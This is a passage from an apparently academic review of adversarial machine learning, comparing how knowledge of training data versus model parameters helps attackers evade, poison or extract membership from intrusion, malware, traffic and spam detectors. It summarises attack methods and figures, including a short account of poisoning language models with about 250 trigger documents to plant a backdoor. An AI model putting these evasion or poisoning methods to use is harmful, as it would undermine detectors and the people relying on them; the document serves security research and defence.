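- The white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters and threshold, and searches for readings that it will accept.
- The black-box attacker knows only that the detector reconstructs readings with deep learning, and never queries it, since a query might raise an alarm. This attacker trains a separate autoencoder on recordings of normal operation and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

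Here, "white-box" and "black-box" describe only the attacker's knowledge of the model. In the main experiments, the black-box attacker had full access to the training data.

| **Sensors within the attacker's reach** | **Attacker** | **Recall, simulated network** | **Recall, real plant** |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Reads and alters all | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| Reads and alters all | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
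| Reads and alters all | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Reads all, alters those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Reads all, alters those of one controller | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Reads all, alters those of one controller | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Reads and alters only those of one controller | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who could replace every reading did not need to know the model. Replaying old recordings worked at least as well as the white-box search, which sometimes reached its step limit. The recordings were real readings taken from the plant at the same time, so the relationships between them matched those the detector had learned.

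Replay was much less effective when the attacker could replace only some of the readings, because old values from some sensors clashed with current values from the rest. On the simulated network, replaying readings from 25 of the 43 sensors made the attack easier to detect, raising recall to 0.94.

The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time. On the real plant, giving the attacker the model lowered recall by 0.24, whether the attacker could alter every sensor or only those of one controller. On the simulated network, it made no difference in either case. Restricting the black-box attacker's changes to one controller raised recall by 0.20 on the simulated network and 0.05 on the real plant. Also taking away the readings from all other sensors raised recall by a further 0.05 on the simulated network and 0.09 on the real plant. The value of each kind of knowledge therefore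 depended heavily on the plant, even though the detector design and the attacks were the same.

Erba and colleagues also gave the black-box attacker less data. On the simulated network, a quarter of the normal records worked nearly as well as all of them, with the detector's recall at 0.16 instead of 0.14. With a tenth of the records, recall rose to 0.25 and results varied more between random selections. On the real plant, less data seemed to help the attacker, as recall fell from 0.31 with all the records to 0.24 with a tenth of them. They suggest that the plant is small and repetitive, and that an autoencoder trained on less data generalises better.

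For an attacker with 5 per cent of the real plant's records, or about 16 hours of readings, the paper gives a recall of 0.24 in one place and 0.50 in another. A recall of 0.24 would mean that 16 hours of readings are plenty, while 0.50 would mean that the attacker had lost most of the benefit. Either figure may also overstate how well an eavesdropper would do, because the records were selected at random. If that means individual readings were drawn from across the two weeks, they covered more of the plant's behaviour than 16 consecutive hours would.

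The black-box attacker didn't need to know the type of network the detector used either. The same falsified readings reduced the recall of two other detectors on the simulated network from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18. In a live test on the real plant, the original detector caught four of five disturbances when nobody concealed them, and none when either the white-box or the black-box attacker altered all the readings.

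### Recordings from a related plant

The attackers in *Baiting AI*, published in January 2026, delay control signals in a liquid-mixing plant but can't change the signals' contents. They target five neural-network detectors of different designs. The detectors' recall was between 0.84 and 0.99 when an attacker delayed signals at random.

An attacker who knew nothing about the detectors but had learned when to strike by practising in a simulated plant reduced their recall to about 0.70. A gray-box attacker, who had recordings of normal operation from a related plant, reduced it to between 0.28 and 0.37. An attacker who had the detectors' weights and thresholds reduced it to at most 0.001. These figures are for a cautious strategy that makes small changes over a long time.

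The drop from 0.70 to about 0.3 can't be attributed to the recordings alone, because the gray-box attacker also knows the families of detector in use and how they typically prepare their input, and may see an unreliable alert signal. Any of these could have helped. Both the gray-box and black-box attackers could also get data from the simulated plant, which *Baiting AI* describes as closely mirroring a real one.

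The same extra knowledge was worth much less to an attacker in a hurry. With a more aggressive strategy, gray-box knowledge reduced recall only from about 0.70 to 0.60 for four of the five detectors. For the fifth, the paper gives a recall of 0.29, but the precision and F1 score beside it imply about 0.59. (Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F1 combines precision with recall.)

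The precision figures raise a doubt about the whole comparison. For every attack record in the test, a detector raises

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

false alarms. Under the cautious strategy, one of the detectors, DenseNet, raised 0.68 false alarms per attack record against the black-box attacker, 0.24 against the gray-box attacker and 0.0002 against the white-box attacker. False alarms come from normal records, so their number shouldn't depend on what the attacker knows. For the same detector and the same normal records to produce these figures, the white-box test would have needed over 3,000 times as many attack records as the black-box test. More than the attacker's knowledge probably changed between the tests, perhaps the detector's threshold or the records that counted as normal.

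### Surrogates for encrypted traffic

Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, measure more cleanly how much an attacker loses by using a surrogate model. They studied classifiers that identify the application behind an encrypted connection from the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets. A censor can use such a classifier to block certain applications. The attacker is a user who wants blocked traffic to pass as a particular allowed application, and can enlarge or delay packets but not shrink them or send them earlier.

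This attacker has no access to the censor's parameters, training data or verdicts, so the attack depends entirely on surrogates trained on other traffic. The study used half of the connections in each of three data sets to train the censor's classifiers, 30 per cent to train the attacker's models and 20 per cent for testing. The surrogate and the target shared no training records, but their records came from the same network.

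Attacks succeeded 89 to 94 per cent of the time against the model the attacker had used to prepare them, and the rate was 5.8 to 14.4 percentage points lower against separately trained models of the same architecture. The separately trained models had different training records and presumably also different random starting points, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. If neither difference can help the attacker, having none of the censor's training records lowered success by at most 14.4 points.

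Matching the architecture brought no visible benefit. Most of the attacks used a surrogate called UniNet, but separately trained UniNet classifiers were the hardest of the four targets to fool on two of the three data sets. The other targets included a support vector machine and a simple probabilistic classifier, which have little in common with UniNet. UniNet may just be harder to fool, so this doesn't prove that knowing the architecture is worthless. By contrast, the attacks on image classifiers by Alecci and colleagues nearly always failed when the architectures differed.

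The quality of the surrogate mattered more. Attacks against the simple probabilistic classifier on video traffic succeeded 84.2 per cent of the time when prepared on UniNet and 72.6 per cent of the time when prepared on a less capable surrogate.

Data from the wrong network was a much bigger handicap than having different records from the right one. Wu and colleagues trained NetGuise on video or VPN traffic and used it against a censor of mobile traffic:

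| **What the attacker had** | **Success against a UniNet censor of mobile traffic** |
|---|---|
| The exact model | About 93 per cent |
| Other records from the same mobile data | 81.5 per cent |
| Video traffic only | 48.5 per cent |
| VPN traffic only | 42.1 per cent |

The earlier threshold example had the same pattern. In this experiment, the attacker's data also covered different applications. The mobile data has 12 classes, the video data four and the VPN data five, so an incomplete list of classes may explain part of the loss. When any wrong label counted as a success, attackers with the wrong network's data still had success rates of 63 to 66 per cent.

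### When the detector retrains

Malware and network traffic change over time, a process called concept drift, and defenders retrain their detectors to keep up. After retraining, any training data or parameters that an attacker copied earlier belong to an old version of the detector.

The threshold example can show how fast this happens. Suppose that the average score of harmless files shifts each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1σ, and that the defender retrains every month on 10,000 new records. An attacker with m records that are t months old needs a margin of

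1.645σ√(1/m + 1/10,000 + 0.01t)

to succeed 95 per cent of the time. For an attacker who has an old threshold instead of records, 1/m becomes 1/10,000 once the detector has retrained.

| **Age of the knowledge** | **Exact threshold** | **400 records** | **25 records** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0.084σ | 0.329σ |
| 1 month | 0.166σ | 0.185σ | 0.368σ |
| 6 months | 0.404σ | 0.412σ | 0.520σ |
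| 12 months | 0.570σ | 0.576σ | 0.658σ |

An attacker who knew the exact threshold six months ago is hardly better off than one with 400 records from that time. Both would do better with 25 current records. These margins assume that the attacker allows for the drift. An attacker with 400 six-month-old records who keeps the margin at 0.084σ succeeds about 63 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

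Retraining causes this loss only if the population has drifted. Without drift, the new threshold would differ from the old one only by sampling error, and an attacker who knew the old threshold would need a margin of just 0.023σ. If the population drifts but the defender doesn't retrain, the old threshold remains exact, and the old data still describes the detector.

Real detectors may replace only a small part of their training data at each update. The detector in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, from April 2026, learns from a fixed collection of files from March to May 2024 and 500 randomly chosen newer files. Each month, a new batch of 500 replaces the last. The fixed collection has about 9,000 training files, assuming the harmless files were split in the same way as the malware. An attacker who obtained this collection once would have about 95 per cent of the training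 files after every update.

But the newer files have a disproportionate influence on training. The training objective gives the classification error on the new files half as much weight as the error on the old ones. If each error is an average over its group, as is usual, the 500 new files account for a third of the total weight, and each counts for about nine times as much as an old one. An attacker with the old collection is therefore at a greater disadvantage than one would expect from the 95 per cent overlap. The new files are also likely to differ from the old ones, because between 27 and 50 per cent of the families in each month's malware had not appeared the month before.

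In that paper's experiments, the attacker always has access to the current detector. An attacker who had its current parameters succeeded every time in all five months tested, so monthly retraining gave no protection against someone who could obtain the new parameters each month. The experiments don't measure how much outdated knowledge would weaken an attack.

Wu and colleagues tested a different kind of retraining, in which the censor learns from the attacks. After each round, the censor added disguised connections to its training data with their true labels, and the attacker then trained a new version of NetGuise against the updated censor. On VPN traffic, the attacker's success rate fell from 82.4 per cent to 62.8 per cent after one round and to 43.5 per cent after four, with each round producing a smaller drop than the one before.

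The success rate of an older attack, which applies the same learned changes to every connection, fell from 18.4 to 8.2 per cent in the first round. A defender can quickly learn to detect such fixed changes. Since the attackers also updated their methods in every round, the results probably understate how much retraining would hinder an attacker who did not update. To measure that directly, researchers would have to attack the new detector with the old data, and separately with the old parameters.

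### Knowledge and permitted changes

The largest gap between white-box and black-box results comes from the April 2026 malware study. The white-box attacker evaded the detector 100 per cent of the time and the black-box attacker 13 per cent. Little of this gap can safely be attributed to knowledge of the model.

The detector converts each program into a picture and classifies the picture. The white-box attacker has the detector's parameters and alters the picture directly, changing each pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its range, with no guarantee that a working program could produce the result. The black-box attacker lacks the parameters but sees the detector's score after each attempt. It uses an existing attack, MalGuise, and has to alter the program itself without breaking it or making it more than 5 per cent larger. The two attackers therefore differ both in what they know and in what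 they can alter. To separate the effects of these differences, the study would also need an attacker who has the parameters but must keep the program working, and one who lacks them but can alter the picture freely.

In the same paper, MalGuise succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes. The attack, the form of access and the restrictions were the same, so the 13 per cent depends on the target and can't be a general effect of not knowing the model. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* suggests that the picture-based network is insensitive to small, local changes, the only kind MalGuise makes.

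The two attacks also seem to exploit different weaknesses. Training on altered pictures cut the white-box attacker's success to as little as 3.2 per cent, but didn't consistently help against altered programs. Training on altered programs cut the black-box attacker's success to between 3 and 5 per cent, but left the detector fully vulnerable to altered pictures. A defender who tested against only one attacker could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

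NetGuise shows how restricting the attacker affects success when knowledge of the model and training data stays the same. The success rates in the previous sections come from an attacker who sees all 30 packets before deciding how to alter the first. Wu and colleagues present this as an upper limit, since a real user has to send each packet before the later ones exist. Under that constraint, average success fell from 82.0 to 33.2 per cent on VPN traffic, and from 81.8 to 5.6 per cent on mobile traffic. This reduced success far more than losing access to the censor's exact parameters and training records did.

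The gap of 5.8 to 14.4 points between the exact model and a separately trained one applies to an attacker who sees everything in advance, and it may differ for the more realistic attacker. Better knowledge of the model might make little difference if most attacks on mobile traffic fail anyway because the user has to act too early. It might also be more valuable, because someone who can't plan ahead would gain more from knowing which early packets matter most.

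The censor's choice of features also limits the attacker. When the censor ignored packet sizes, NetGuise's success on VPN traffic fell from 82.4 to 42.3 per cent. When it used only the packets' directions, which the attacker can't alter, success fell to 2.7 per cent. But the censor also became much worse at classifying ordinary traffic. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, dropped from 97 per cent to 62 per cent without packet sizes and to 42 per cent with directions alone.

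Looking at more packets protected the censor without that drawback, though the censor has to wait longer before it can block anything. The attacker succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time when the censor looked at 50 packets instead of 30, and 26.1 per cent when it looked at 100, while the F1 score stayed above 97 per cent. In these tests, the attacker still altered only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knew that the censor was looking at 100 could have disguised the rest as well, so part of the protection came from the attacker not knowing which features the detector used.

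## Experiments on poisoning and membership inference

Unlike in evasion, knowing a detector's parameters can't fully replace knowing the data in poisoning and membership inference. Researchers have studied both attacks with different levels of attacker knowledge about data, though the data isn't always the training data.

### Guessing the words of an email

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their attacker wants the filter to block legitimate email, either so much of it that users switch the filter off, or one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends emails that the filter later trains on, always labeled as spam.

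SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out a correction for words with few examples, the score is

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. Suppose the filter has trained on 2,500 emails of each kind, and a word appears in ten legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0. If the attacker adds 100 emails containing the word, its score rises to 0.91. For a word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate emails, the same 100 emails raise the score only to 0.09. Most words are rare, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out in a later review of this attack. An attacker can therefore change the scores of most words without knowing how often the filter has seen them.

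Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as a probability, for each word, that it will appear in the next legitimate email. An attacker who knows nothing does best to include every possible word, which in practice might mean sending a whole English dictionary. A list of the 90,000 most common words in online newsgroups worked better than a dictionary of 98,568 words, because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 such emails added to a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate email, counting messages it marked "unsure". But the emails were so long that, when they made up 2 per cent of messages, those in the newsgroup attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original email.

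An attacker who wants to block one message can send much shorter emails that contain only the words they expect the message to use. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker guess each word of the target message correctly with a probability of 10, 30, 50 or 90 per cent. Success rose with the share guessed. With 300 attack emails and an original training set of 5,000, guessing 30 per cent of the words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time.

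These figures are rough because there were only 20 target emails. A result of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 81 per cent. The paper also describes the 300 attack emails as 16 per cent of the original training set, although 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.

The filter has not yet received the target email, so the experiment varies knowledge of a future input, not of the training data. Neither attacker needed to see the filter's training email. The better-informed attacker gained precision, which also made the attack harder to detect. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how much each new email harms the filter's accuracy on known messages and rejects the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary email in a small trial without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it couldn't identify emails aimed at a single message, because they might not reduce accuracy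 on any message the defender already had.

### How much of a network the attacker can see

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, varied what the attacker knows about a detector's training traffic. The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, and learns the few patterns that account for most of the normal variation. It raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit those patterns. The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route. While the detector collects a week of training data, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, to that route so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

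All the attackers know what kind of detector the network uses, but they differ in what they know about the traffic:

- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about it and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- The locally informed attacker sees the current traffic on the link where they enter the network, and adds more chaff when that link is already busy.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

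Rubinstein and colleagues used real traffic from 54 links in Abilene, an American research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent of floods from the locally informed attacker, according to Huang and colleagues, and 38 per cent of those from the globally informed one. With about 30 per cent chaff, the globally informed attacker succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Rubinstein and colleagues warn, however, that so much chaff would probably attract attention.

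An attacker who could see one link therefore got about 70 per cent of the improvement that complete knowledge gave. Most of the ten-point gap probably comes from knowledge. Only the globally informed attacker can add chaff to any link, but this extra freedom was of little use, because the approximate best strategy that Rubinstein and colleagues worked out for that attacker put chaff only on the links along the target route. Since nobody can know future traffic, 38 per cent is best read as a limit on what knowledge could achieve with that much chaff.

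An attacker can partly make up for a lack of knowledge by poisoning the training data slowly. In a "boiling frog" attack, a locally informed attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and slightly more each week after that. Before each retraining, the defender removes any traffic that the detector flags, but each new detector lets more chaff through than the last. Huang and colleagues report that increases of 5 or 15 per cent a week raised the miss rate significantly within a few weeks, while increases of 1 or 2 per cent took much longer. This test used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed too much between weeks for even the unpoisoned detector to work consistently.

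### Separating features, algorithms, records and control

The spam and network studies each vary one kind of knowledge. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give their model its name:

- **Features:** which of the detector's features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithms:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including its settings.
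- **Instances:** which labelled training records the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Model knowledge covers features and algorithms, and data knowledge covers instances. Leverage isn't a form of knowledge, though several of the malware experiments described earlier varied leverage and knowledge together.

StingRay, the poisoning attack by Suciu and colleagues, is designed to make a detector accept one chosen malicious app while classifying everything else as before. The attacker adds harmless apps that share some of the malicious app's features, but can't choose their labels, which the defender assigns. The target model was a reconstruction of Drebin, an Android malware detector with 545,333 features. Suciu and colleagues attempted 1,717 attacks in each condition, with at most 425 poison apps per attack, or about 0.5 per cent of the training set.

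The experiments measure three success rates. The expected rate is the share of attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate. The actual rate is the share that worked on the target when the attacker launched only those that had worked on the surrogate. The potential rate is the share that would have worked on the target if the attacker had launched them all.

| **What the attacker lacked** | **Expected** | **Actual** | **Potential** |
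|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 per cent of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 per cent of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| The training algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| The algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| Nine-tenths of the training records | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| All the training records, but had 8,514 similar ones | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| All the training records, but had 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% | 39% |
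| The ability to change about 60 per cent of the features | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Limited knowledge of the features reduced attackers' success the most. An attacker who knew 60 per cent of the features succeeded less than half as often as one who knew them all but had only a tenth of the training records. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping some features secret is the most promising defence for this kind of detector.

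Having the vendor's own records made little difference when the attacker had only a tenth of them. That attacker had about 8,500 records and an actual success rate of 27 per cent, while an attacker with 8,514 other records from the same population reached 21 per cent. Their potential success rates differed by only three points. The single-threshold example showed the same pattern. Suciu and colleagues instead emphasise that poison works better when the records it imitates are also in the target's training set. That could explain part of the gap between 39 and 50 per cent potential success in the table, but the attacker with 43,865 similar records also had only about half as many records as the defender.

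Attackers with poor knowledge also misjudged their chances. Those with a tenth of the training records expected to succeed 69 per cent of the time but managed only 27 per cent. A few dozen poison apps make up a much larger share of 8,500 records than of 85,000, so the surrogate was probably easier to poison than the target. Attackers who didn't know the algorithm's settings underestimated their chances. Their poison would have worked 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a fully informed attacker, but they held back many attacks because the surrogate wrongly predicted failure.

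Even when attackers knew everything, their success depended on which features they could change. When they could change only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, success fell from 50 to 32 per cent. In a test on a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, fully informed attackers succeeded 63 per cent of the time when they could influence many of the features and 5 per cent when they couldn't.

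Results for an image classifier were quite different. StingRay's actual success rate was 70 per cent with full knowledge and stayed between 62 and 78 per cent across all the restrictions on features, architecture, records and leverage. Each figure comes from 100 target pictures, so chance could explain differences of this size. Chance could also explain why an attacker with more records did slightly worse in one comparison, though Suciu and colleagues suggest a more elaborate reason.

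Suciu and colleagues also tested an evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. Its success fell from 80 per cent with full knowledge to 18 per cent when the attacker had 70 per cent of the training records. Much of the fall may come from not having the exact parameters, because the attacker with fewer records also had to train a surrogate, while the fully informed attacker used the target itself. In poisoning, by contrast, the defender retrains after the attack, so even a fully informed attacker faces a model that doesn't yet exist. On the image classifier, randomness in training made the fully informed attacker's expected and actual success differ by eight points.

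### Poison in a malware vendor's incoming files

In the May 2026 study by Dolejš and colleagues, the attacker has only public data and a surrogate model. The attacker alters malicious files without breaking them and places them among the files the vendor collects for retraining.

In the most damaging test, altered files made up 2.85 per cent of the data, and the detector's recall on malicious files fell from 94.7 to 86.0 per cent. This happened only when the vendor labelled the altered files as harmless, and performance remained stable when it labelled them correctly. An attacker would therefore gain more from knowing how the vendor assigns labels than from having a few more of its files.

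The damage was also less serious than the fall in recall suggests. The poisoned detector used a higher threshold, 0.79 instead of 0.60, and its false-alarm rate fell from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent. The probability that it scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one stayed at about 99.2 per cent, so the vendor could probably recover much of the lost recall by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

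More heavily altered files did less harm, although they made up a larger share of the data. At between 5 and 7 per cent of the data, they left recall at about 93 per cent. The lightest alterations changed the surrogate's classification from malicious to harmless for only 2.9 per cent of files, while the heaviest did so for 50.8 per cent, so an attacker who chose poison by how well it evaded the surrogate would have picked the less damaging files. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the detector's decision boundary and so have more influence on its final position.

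A filter made of three separate models removed 95.6 per cent of the most heavily altered files before training, but it also rejected 15.5 per cent of the clean data. All attackers in the study had the same knowledge, so the results show that public data can be enough to do some damage, but they don't show how much more the private training set would have helped.

### Controlling data without knowing it

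In a dictionary attack on a spam filter, the attacker controls part of the training data but cannot read the rest. Researchers usually give the size of the controlled part as a percentage. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that, for one kind of attack on language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage.

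Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 of them were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attacker did not need to know what the other documents contained.

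In the single-threshold detector, by contrast, a fixed number of poison records has less effect as the training set grows. The difference plausibly arises because no clean examples contain the trigger phrase, so none offset the poison. In the spam formula, likewise, if a word never appears in legitimate email, h is zero and the word's score is 1 after poisoning, however much other email the filter was trained on. If the word appears in 0.4 per cent of legitimate email, 100 attack emails raise its score to 0.91 when there are 2,500 emails of each kind, but only to 0.50 when there are 25,000.

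The attacker still needs to know that the trigger is rare in the training data, and can make this very likely by inventing an unusual phrase. The fixed-number result may not apply to an attacker who wants a detector to accept an ordinary malicious file with no trigger, because the attack has to overcome what the detector learns from clean data about similar files. Making a model produce gibberish is also a simpler change than many that an attacker might want. Still, the result gives vendors a reason not to assume that a larger training set makes poisoning harder.

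### Comparison data for membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker usually trains a surrogate on comparison data and studies how its outputs differ between records that were in its training set and records that weren't. The attacker then looks for the same differences in the target's outputs. The comparison data can be real records from the same population, records generated from statistics, or a different data set.

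Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used real and invented records to attack a model that sorted shoppers into 100 types. When the attacker had real records from the same population, 93.5 per cent of the records identified as training data were correctly identified. This fell to 79.5 per cent when the attacker invented records using only how common each purchase was, and to 89.6 per cent when the attacker generated them by querying the target model. Purchase frequencies leave out the relationships between purchases, which the target's answers partly reveal.

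Truex and colleagues instead added random noise to real records that weren't in the training set. Accuracy declined slightly for CIFAR-10 and hardly at all for the shopping data. The number of comparison records mattered more than their accuracy. With shoppers divided into 20 types, results stopped improving at around 700 records. With 50 types, and for CIFAR-10, they were still improving at the largest sizes tested. Noisy copies of real records keep at least some of the relationships between features, so this doesn't show that invented records would do as well.

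Errors in the record under investigation were more harmful. An attacker who knew about 90 per cent of the record and guessed the rest did roughly as well as one who knew it exactly, but accuracy fell clearly as the noise increased. Truex and colleagues therefore advise an attacker with limited resources to concentrate first on that record, then on collecting more comparison data, and only then on making the comparison data accurate. For a vendor's malware detector, the record is a file, so an outsider who has the file knows the record exactly.

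An attacker can also train the surrogate on data unrelated to the target's. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested this and found that the attack often lost little accuracy. The attacker uses the surrogate only to learn how a model's confidence differs between records it was trained on and other records. Many models share that tendency, so the surrogate doesn't need to reproduce the target's decisions. In evasion, by contrast, data from the wrong network nearly halved the attacker's success against the censor of mobile traffic. *ML-Leaks* also describes an attacker who trains no surrogate and relies on a simple confidence cutoff.

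The target and its training data affected the results more than the attacker's preparation did. Truex and colleagues attacked decision trees that sorted shoppers into types. They correctly classified 95.7 per cent of records as members or non-members when there were 100 types, and 82.3 per cent when there were ten. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. With more classes, each record has more effect on the boundaries between them. Attacks on a two-class model that predicted people's income were only 59.9 per cent accurate. Most security detectors also have two classes, which may make them less vulnerable, though the income data differed from the shopping data in other ways too.

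Attack accuracy also varied greatly with the type of model. On the dataset with 100 types of shopper, attacks were 90.2 per cent accurate against logistic regression but 57.6 per cent against naive Bayes, which treats each feature separately, so one added training record changes it very little. A decision tree, by contrast, may grow a new branch for one unusual record.

Truex and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know the target model's type. In five of the seven data sets, the most accurate attack used a surrogate of a different type from the target, although the advantage was usually less than 0.1 percentage points. A bad choice of surrogate could still make the attack much less accurate. Against a decision tree trained on CIFAR-10, attacks using surrogates based on logistic regression were about 89 to 91 per cent accurate in most tests, while those using surrogates based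 on naive Bayes were 61 to 67 per cent accurate.

Good comparison data doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed against a model trained on a very large dataset. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked language models of up to a billion parameters. They trained many reference models, some with the target record and some without it, on text from the same public collection as the target model's. Few attackers would have comparable data or computing power. The attacks did better than chance, but in practical settings the probability of ranking a training record above an unused one stayed below 70 per cent.

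### The attacker who knows every record but one

The attacker in differential privacy, who knows every training record except one, tries to learn about that one from the trained model. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, training on either of the two sets produces any given model with almost the same probability. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the possibilities to D and D′ and considers them equally likely. After seeing the model, the attacker can guess correctly with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5 per cent for ε = 0.1, 73.1 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.3 per cent for ε = 5.

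Such an attacker is unrealistic, but assuming one means the defender doesn't have to guess what outsiders know. An attacker who knows fewer of the other records can't do better, provided that the presence of each record is independent of the presence of the others. If a vendor always adds ten related files together, evidence about any of them applies to all ten, and the limit for the group uses 10ε in place of ε.

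The single-threshold detector shows how much difference the last few records can make. Its threshold reveals the average training score, so an attacker who knows 9,999 of the 10,000 scores can find the missing one by subtraction. Now suppose that k of the other scores are also unknown, and that the attacker knows the mean and standard deviation of the population. Their uncertainty about the missing score, measured as a standard deviation, is

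σ√(k / (k + 1)).

With 99 other scores unknown, this is 0.995σ, almost the same as if the attacker had never seen the threshold. With one other score unknown, it is 0.71σ, and with none it is zero. Having 99 per cent of the training data is therefore almost useless for this purpose, but having all but one record gives the exact answer. For an evasion attacker, by contrast, the first few hundred records brought most of the benefit.

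Adding a small amount of noise to the threshold prevents an attacker from accurately recovering a missing score by subtraction. If the scores all lie within a range of 10σ, replacing one file can move the average by at most 0.001σ. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.001σ/ε makes the threshold ε-differentially private. At ε = 1, the noise typically moves the threshold by about 0.001σ, which hardly affects the detector. But recovering the missing score multiplies this error by 10,000, so the attacker's estimate is typically wrong by about 10σ. Private training usually reduces a complex model's accuracy more than this, because the model has many more parameters to protect.

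The noise does not protect against an evasion attacker who learns the noisy threshold, but differential privacy does limit poisoning, whatever the attacker knows about the data. Replacing m records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(mε). At ε = 0.1, ten poison records can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. For 250 records, the limit is a factor of about 72 billion, which is too large to provide any protection.

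## What attackers of deployed systems can find out

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what the attacker knew. An attacker of a deployed detector can use only what the owner publishes, what the product reveals in use, and what they can guess, buy or steal.

### What companies open to outsiders

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Each participant picked one project and said whether third parties could access its training data, parameters and outputs, and how many queries they could submit.

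| **Part of the system** | **Open to third parties** | **Not accessible** |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The remaining participants restricted access in some way or didn't answer. Companies guarded their training data and their parameters about equally closely. The most common arrangement, at 32.8 per cent, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1 per cent gave outsiders no access to inputs, outputs, training data or the model. About five participants opened everything except the training data, and about seven opened everything except the model.

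Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. An evasion attacker who needs both the parameters and the ability to submit inputs would have had them for 4.1 per cent of the systems, and one who needs only query access would have had it for 34.6 per cent. Query limits tended to be either strict or absent. Of the participants, 15.5 per cent allowed fewer than 100 queries over the model's lifetime, and about as many set no limit. The attacks in eight of the 11 black-box evasion papers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 24 per cent of participants allowed at least 1,000, which is enough for all eight. The share who set a limit between 100 and 1,000, only 4.8 per cent, therefore understates how practical these attacks are.

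Poisoning researchers make generous assumptions about attackers too. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker alters between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three, more. To estimate what outsiders could alter in practice, Grosse and colleagues asked what share of the training data came from public sources, and concluded that shares of 10 to 30 per cent were rare. But the questionnaire offered no answer between 15 and 25 per cent, so few respondents could have reported one. The public share is also only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter, because someone who can edit one website can't edit all the others.

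Answers to the same question suggest how much of a closed training set an outsider might know. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 47 per cent used no public data, about 42 per cent took at least 1 per cent of their data from public sources, and 17 per cent took more than half. Like the attacker in Dolejš and colleagues, an outsider could find many of the same records without knowing which ones the company had kept. Almost half of all participants started from someone else's trained model and trained it further on their own data, so an attacker who identifies the original model knows something about the parameters of the finished one.

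These figures may not describe security detectors well. Only 13.7 per cent of participants worked in cybersecurity, and the survey counted a company's clients as insiders, not as third parties. Anyone who buys an antivirus product is a client, so the figures may understate the access that attackers of commercial detectors have. The participants were also volunteers, found mainly through social media and professional networks, and they could report only the kinds of access they knew about.

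### An intruder and a network detector

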